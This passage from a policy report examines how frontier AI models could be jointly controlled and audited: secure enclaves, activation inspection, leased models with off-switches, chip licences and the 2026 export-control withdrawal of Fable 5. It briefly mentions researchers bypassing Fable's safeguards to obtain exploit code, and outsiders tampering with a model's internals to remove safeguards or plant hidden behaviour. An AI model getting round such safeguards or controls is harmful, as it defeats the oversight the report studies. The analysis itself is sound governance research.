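Schnabl and colleagues, all at Cambridge, built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They ran the model in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which have no GPUs, and it produced 1.84 tokens a second. An uncompressed copy on an unprotected GPU produced 202 tokens a second.

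The enclave itself caused little of this difference. The model generated only 2.04 tokens a second on the same number of processor cores without an enclave. By the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper's headline ratio of 21.7 uses the price on a processor without an enclave.

Compression also affected the results. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly in the enclave, compared with 58.9% for the full model on the GPU, so an audit of a compressed model is only an approximate guide to the full one. An enclave with a GPU would remove much of the need for compression, and Schnabl and colleagues expected it to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

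Another suggestion is to run the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This would give the parties more reason to believe the result, and it could help governments that don't want to depend on a single chip company. But every enclave receives the weights and the questions, so a flaw in any one of them could expose both.

### Looking inside a model with 744 billion weights

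The Gemini evaluations used only prompts and answers. Some faults may be visible only in a model's internal activations, and developers are especially reluctant to give outsiders access to those. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) propose a "verifiable clean room" for this purpose. They work at Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

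Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tried it on Tinfoil's platform with GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The trial used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK institute that copies out activations as each layer runs. In Pour Demain's design, an auditor can also alter activations to see how the model responds, and controls on outgoing data limit what leaves the enclave.

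Protection added 6.7% to GLM-5.1's running time in ordinary use and 33.4% with the inspection tool attached. The tool cannot copy activations while the GPU is replaying a recorded group of commands, so the main processor has to send every command separately through the encrypted channel.

Inspection was slow even without an enclave in measurements on another model. An ordinary job took 0.445 seconds with protection off. Attaching the tool raised this to 1.567 seconds, and turning protection on raised it to 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as the ordinary job. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect to recover some of this time by recording commands for all layers except those under inspection.

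Pour Demain's trial is the best evidence that an enclave can host a detailed audit of a very large model, because GLM-5.1 is much closer to frontier scale than a model that fits on one GPU. But no developer with secret weights took part, and the trial had nothing to protect. As with GPT-2 in 2024, an auditor who failed to get approval could have downloaded the model. Google's pilots involved real secrets on both sides, but used a small model.

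### A leased model with an off-switch

An older prototype applies joint control to the use of a model rather than to a test. Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration with the start-up Mithril Security in which a "custodian" leases a model to a "borrower". The model runs on the borrower's machines, inside an Intel enclave that hides the weights. The custodian receives reliable measurements of how much the borrower uses the model and has an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove.

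The institute said the prototype was not necessarily ready to deploy. It ran on ordinary processors, which are slow for AI, and still needed defences against known attacks on the hardware. The institute imagined a country such as the United States one day leasing advanced models to its allies in this way.

As with OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, either side could stop the leased copy at any time, but the custodian would keep the original and could lease it to somebody else without the borrower's consent.

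## What published documents show about who controls frontier models

No frontier developer appears to have reported that an outside organisation holds a key or share that its model needs to run. Outsiders do influence these models through laws, agreements and requests. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to end every customer's access to two Anthropic models, but Anthropic still had the weights and switched the models off itself.

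### Two signatures inside one company

Some developers require two-party authorisation, which means an employee who wants access to a model's weights needs a colleague's approval. Anthropic listed this measure in May 2025 among the security controls it was introducing for its most capable models. It makes theft harder, because a stolen password is no longer enough and a dishonest employee needs an accomplice.

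Both employees answer to the same management, though, which can tell them to approve a request, replace either of them or drop the rule. If a company and a regulator each held half of a decryption key, the chief executive could dismiss an engineer who refused to use the company's half, but could not dismiss the regulator.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, provides for outside experts to review its risk reports. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are separate from management, request such a review and approve the reviewers. These powers do not give the trust control over model weights or training runs.

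According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also promises in the policy to keep certain access and security controls on models that cross its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic operates these controls itself.

Six large AI companies accepted more outside checking when they signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. In December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and aim for a first committee review by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

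The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding. An auditor who found the controls were failing could tell the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. But the accord doesn't give the auditor the power to stop the model by withholding approval.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

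Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Lawfare described this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

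The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could write the same code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests), which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. This is the company's own account, and it had an interest in showing that the danger was small.

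On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Four days later it lifted the controls altogether, 18 days after imposing them by Axios' count in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Secretary wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Customers regained access on 1 July.

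The episode comes close to meeting the criteria for shared governance. Anthropic and the Commerce Department were independent of each other, the models were frontier models in live use, and for 18 days Anthropic could not lawfully serve foreign customers without the government's consent. But the requirement was temporary and narrow, and no technology enforced it. As Anthropic describes the order, it restricted foreign nationals' access but did not stop American staff from running the models or training new ones.

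### How a legal order differs from a technical veto

| | The June 2026 order | A technical veto |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The model keeps running | The model stays off |
| Speed | The company switched off the models on the day it received the order | The model stops at the next step that needs the missing key or share |
| Reversal | Partial after 14 days, complete after 18 | As soon as the holder cooperates, unless it has lost the key |
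| Who carries it out | The developer's staff | The hardware or the protocol |
| What it covers | Whatever access the order names | Only copies that need the key or share |

The first difference matters most in practice. A government has to notice a problem, decide to act and find a legal basis before it can issue an order. Fable 5 had already been public for three days by the time the government issued one. With a technical veto, the developer would have needed the other party's cooperation before it could offer the model to anyone.

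The order also depended on Anthropic's compliance. The company disagreed with it but obeyed within hours, as expected of a large American company that the government could punish for refusing. A thief or a foreign developer would have had much less reason to obey. Lawfare reports that the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model anyone could download, and marketed it by promising access without borders.

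A technical veto does not rely on obedience, but a legal order can cover every copy a company has, including original weights that the veto would miss. Law is also easier to adapt. The Commerce Department, for example, could exempt selected organisations without redesigning the model or its servers, while a technical system can make such exceptions only if its designers have provided for them. Technical limits can also make an order less precise in practice, as when Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones under the June order.

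### Voluntary access and government requests

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process that measures how capable they are at hacking. Developers and the government would choose the trusted partners together.

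The executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without an existing legal power or a new law. Export controls gave the administration considerable power over models that companies had already released.

They may also have influenced later releases. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the government cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concludes that this framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

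The think tank is a strong critic of the administration, and nobody outside OpenAI can know whether the company would have agreed without that example. But a later remark by Emil Michael, vice-chair of the White House's AI task force, supports the think tank's reading. He indicated that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not cooperate, according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*

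Government testing began before this framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered models to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, and many other leading developers have since done the same. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has similar arrangements. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. These arrangements let the institutes find weaknesses and press for repairs, but the companies still choose whether to take part and what to release.

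The European Union has a firmer legal basis for oversight than the United States. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, contrasts the classified American threshold with the published powers of the EU's AI Office. Under the EU's AI Act, the office can demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. A developer that refused would be breaking the law but would still have the model's weights and could still run it.

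### What RUSI found about access for outside evaluators

RUSI also studied how developers could give independent evaluators deeper access without losing control of their models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual experts, involving 39 people in all. Google supported the project. The study covered only closed models and left out access by regulators.

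Hurel and colleagues used three levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator can send prompts and read the answers. At the middle level, the evaluator can see some of the model's internal workings or fine-tune it. At the highest, the evaluator has access to the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents.

They then rated how much each type of access would contribute to particular security risks. A "high" rating meant an attack would be significantly harder without that access. Reading a model's internals was rated high for theft and accidental exposure. Permission to change the internals was the most dangerous type overall, because an attacker could remove safeguards or add hidden behaviour that would affect every later user. Sending prompts was among the safest, though someone could still use the answers to train an imitation of the model.

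These ratings are expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Companies disclose few security incidents, so the experts had little data.

The study found no shared international standard for outside access. Developers decided case by case, and neither they nor the evaluators had an agreed definition of "adequate" access. Hurel and colleagues propose a "shared governance framework" of common terms, security standards and information exchanges, which would not give evaluators joint control of a model.

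The recommended safeguards leave technical control with the developer. Evaluators share responsibility for contracts and for most of the procedures, but the developer is responsible for every technical measure, including secure enclaves for work with weights and login credentials that expire automatically. The list of safeguards has no separate entry for tampering with a model, although that is one of the main dangers of letting an outsider change its internals.

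### Joint control built into chips

Some proposals would put joint control into the chips that run AI models, so that a developer could not escape it by keeping a copy of the weights. The idea of requiring several signatures before a large training run could take the form of a licence for each chip:

1. The manufacturer builds the signatories' public keys into the chip.
2. The parties agree on a licence that names the chip, a maximum amount of computation and an end date, and each of them signs it.
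3. The chip checks the signatures and works until it reaches one of the limits.
4. If no new licence arrives, the chip stops or slows down.

Suppose three parties approve a training run that takes 2,500 chips 100 days, and each licence lasts 30 days. Each chip would need four licences, for a total of 10,000 licences and 30,000 signatures. Computers could easily produce the signatures once people had approved the run. But a party that changed its mind the day after a renewal would have to wait 29 days for its veto to take effect. Daily licences would shorten the wait, but then a signatory's computer failure could stop the run within a day.

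Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would add a second processor to monitor the AI chip and block work that broke an agreed rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run. A tamper-resistant casing would protect both processors. Because the rules could change, several parties would share control only if every change needed their signatures.

Neither proposal's joint-control mechanism has a known prototype. Ansari's 2026 review found no prototypes of multi-party cryptographic control, which would include the signatures both designs need. The closest tested device is the Future of Life Institute's leased model, but a single custodian controlled its off-switch.

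Chip licences would not cover chips already in use or chips from a manufacturer that refused to take part. As with enclaves, whoever owned the building that housed the chips might be able to break the hardware's protection.

### Arguments for and against a technical veto

The clearest reason to split a model's weights among several holders is to protect them from theft and leaks. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues cite this as an example of accidental exposure. No government order could have recalled every copy. If each researcher had received only a share of the weights, no single recipient would have had a complete model to leak.

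A veto could also keep the company or government that controls a model from misusing it. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and refuse it to another. It wants Congress to address this with disclosure rules and judicial review. If approval also required a key from an independent body, an official could not simply ignore the rules, though someone would have to make sure the key holder stayed independent.

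Critics can object that shared control risks deadlock. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. If both had held essential keys, either could have kept the model off for as long as the disagreement lasted. A court or legislature can settle a legal dispute, but it cannot run the model if a foreign party withholds its key. Requiring only a quorum of keyholders, rather than all of them, would reduce this risk.

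A veto also would not have helped the foreign customers who lost Fable 5. RUSI's commentary warns that allied countries can lose a frontier model overnight if the United States wishes. An essential share would let Britain or France stop the model too, but not keep it running against American wishes. For that they would need a full copy, or enough shares between them to outvote the United States.

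Shared control could speed up some emergency responses and slow others. A key holder could stop a dangerous model without waiting for a legal order. Repairing the model might take longer if every update needed all the parties' approval. For example, each party would have had to review Anthropic's new classifier before it could be deployed. The parties could approve small safety updates in advance, but a developer might then present a more important change as a safety update.

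Responsibility might also become less clear. If three organisations approved a use that caused harm, each could blame the others, and a party that withheld its key might never have to explain why. Legal control can be unclear too. The June letter gave Anthropic little explanation, and the Cato Institute notes that no published rule specifies which agency judges whether companies have kept their commitments. But a law can require reasons and allow an appeal, while a cryptographic protocol only checks for the required keys or signatures.

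Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. That seems sufficient between a company and its own government, since the June order worked within hours. Technical vetoes are more useful where law is weak, particularly between governments that do not recognise each other's courts or when a thief might copy the weights. But the parties would also find it hardest to agree on whose hardware to trust in those cases.

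### How much silence can prove

No public report describes joint control of a frontier model. This is some evidence that no such arrangement exists, but its strength depends on who would have reported one. Companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret, and the system cards that developers publish with new models concentrate on abilities and safety tests. If a system card doesn't describe key management, that is only weak evidence that no outsider holds a key.

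US officials finalised the American framework for testing AI models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The public might therefore not know if it required technical controls. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' article, so the two are not independent assessments.

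The absence of any report is much stronger evidence against a jointly controlled commercial model than against a classified one. In an example with invented numbers, a jointly controlled frontier model exists in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds. If the model is commercial, someone would have reported the arrangement in 80 of those 100 worlds. Without a report, there remain 20 worlds with such a model and 900 without, so the chance that one exists falls from 10% to about 2%. If the model is classified, perhaps only five of the 100 worlds would have produced a report. That leaves 95 worlds with such a model and 900 without, so the chance falls only to about 9.5%.

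A commercial arrangement would be hard to hide for long. Engineers at several organisations would have to build and maintain it, customers would notice when one party refused to cooperate, and a publicly traded company would probably have to warn investors that another organisation could switch off its main product.

The June withdrawal is more direct evidence. If the US government had held a necessary key to Fable 5, it could have withheld the key instead of ordering Anthropic to act. The government therefore very probably had no technical veto over that model at the time. This does not rule out a veto arranged after June, or one over models on classified networks.
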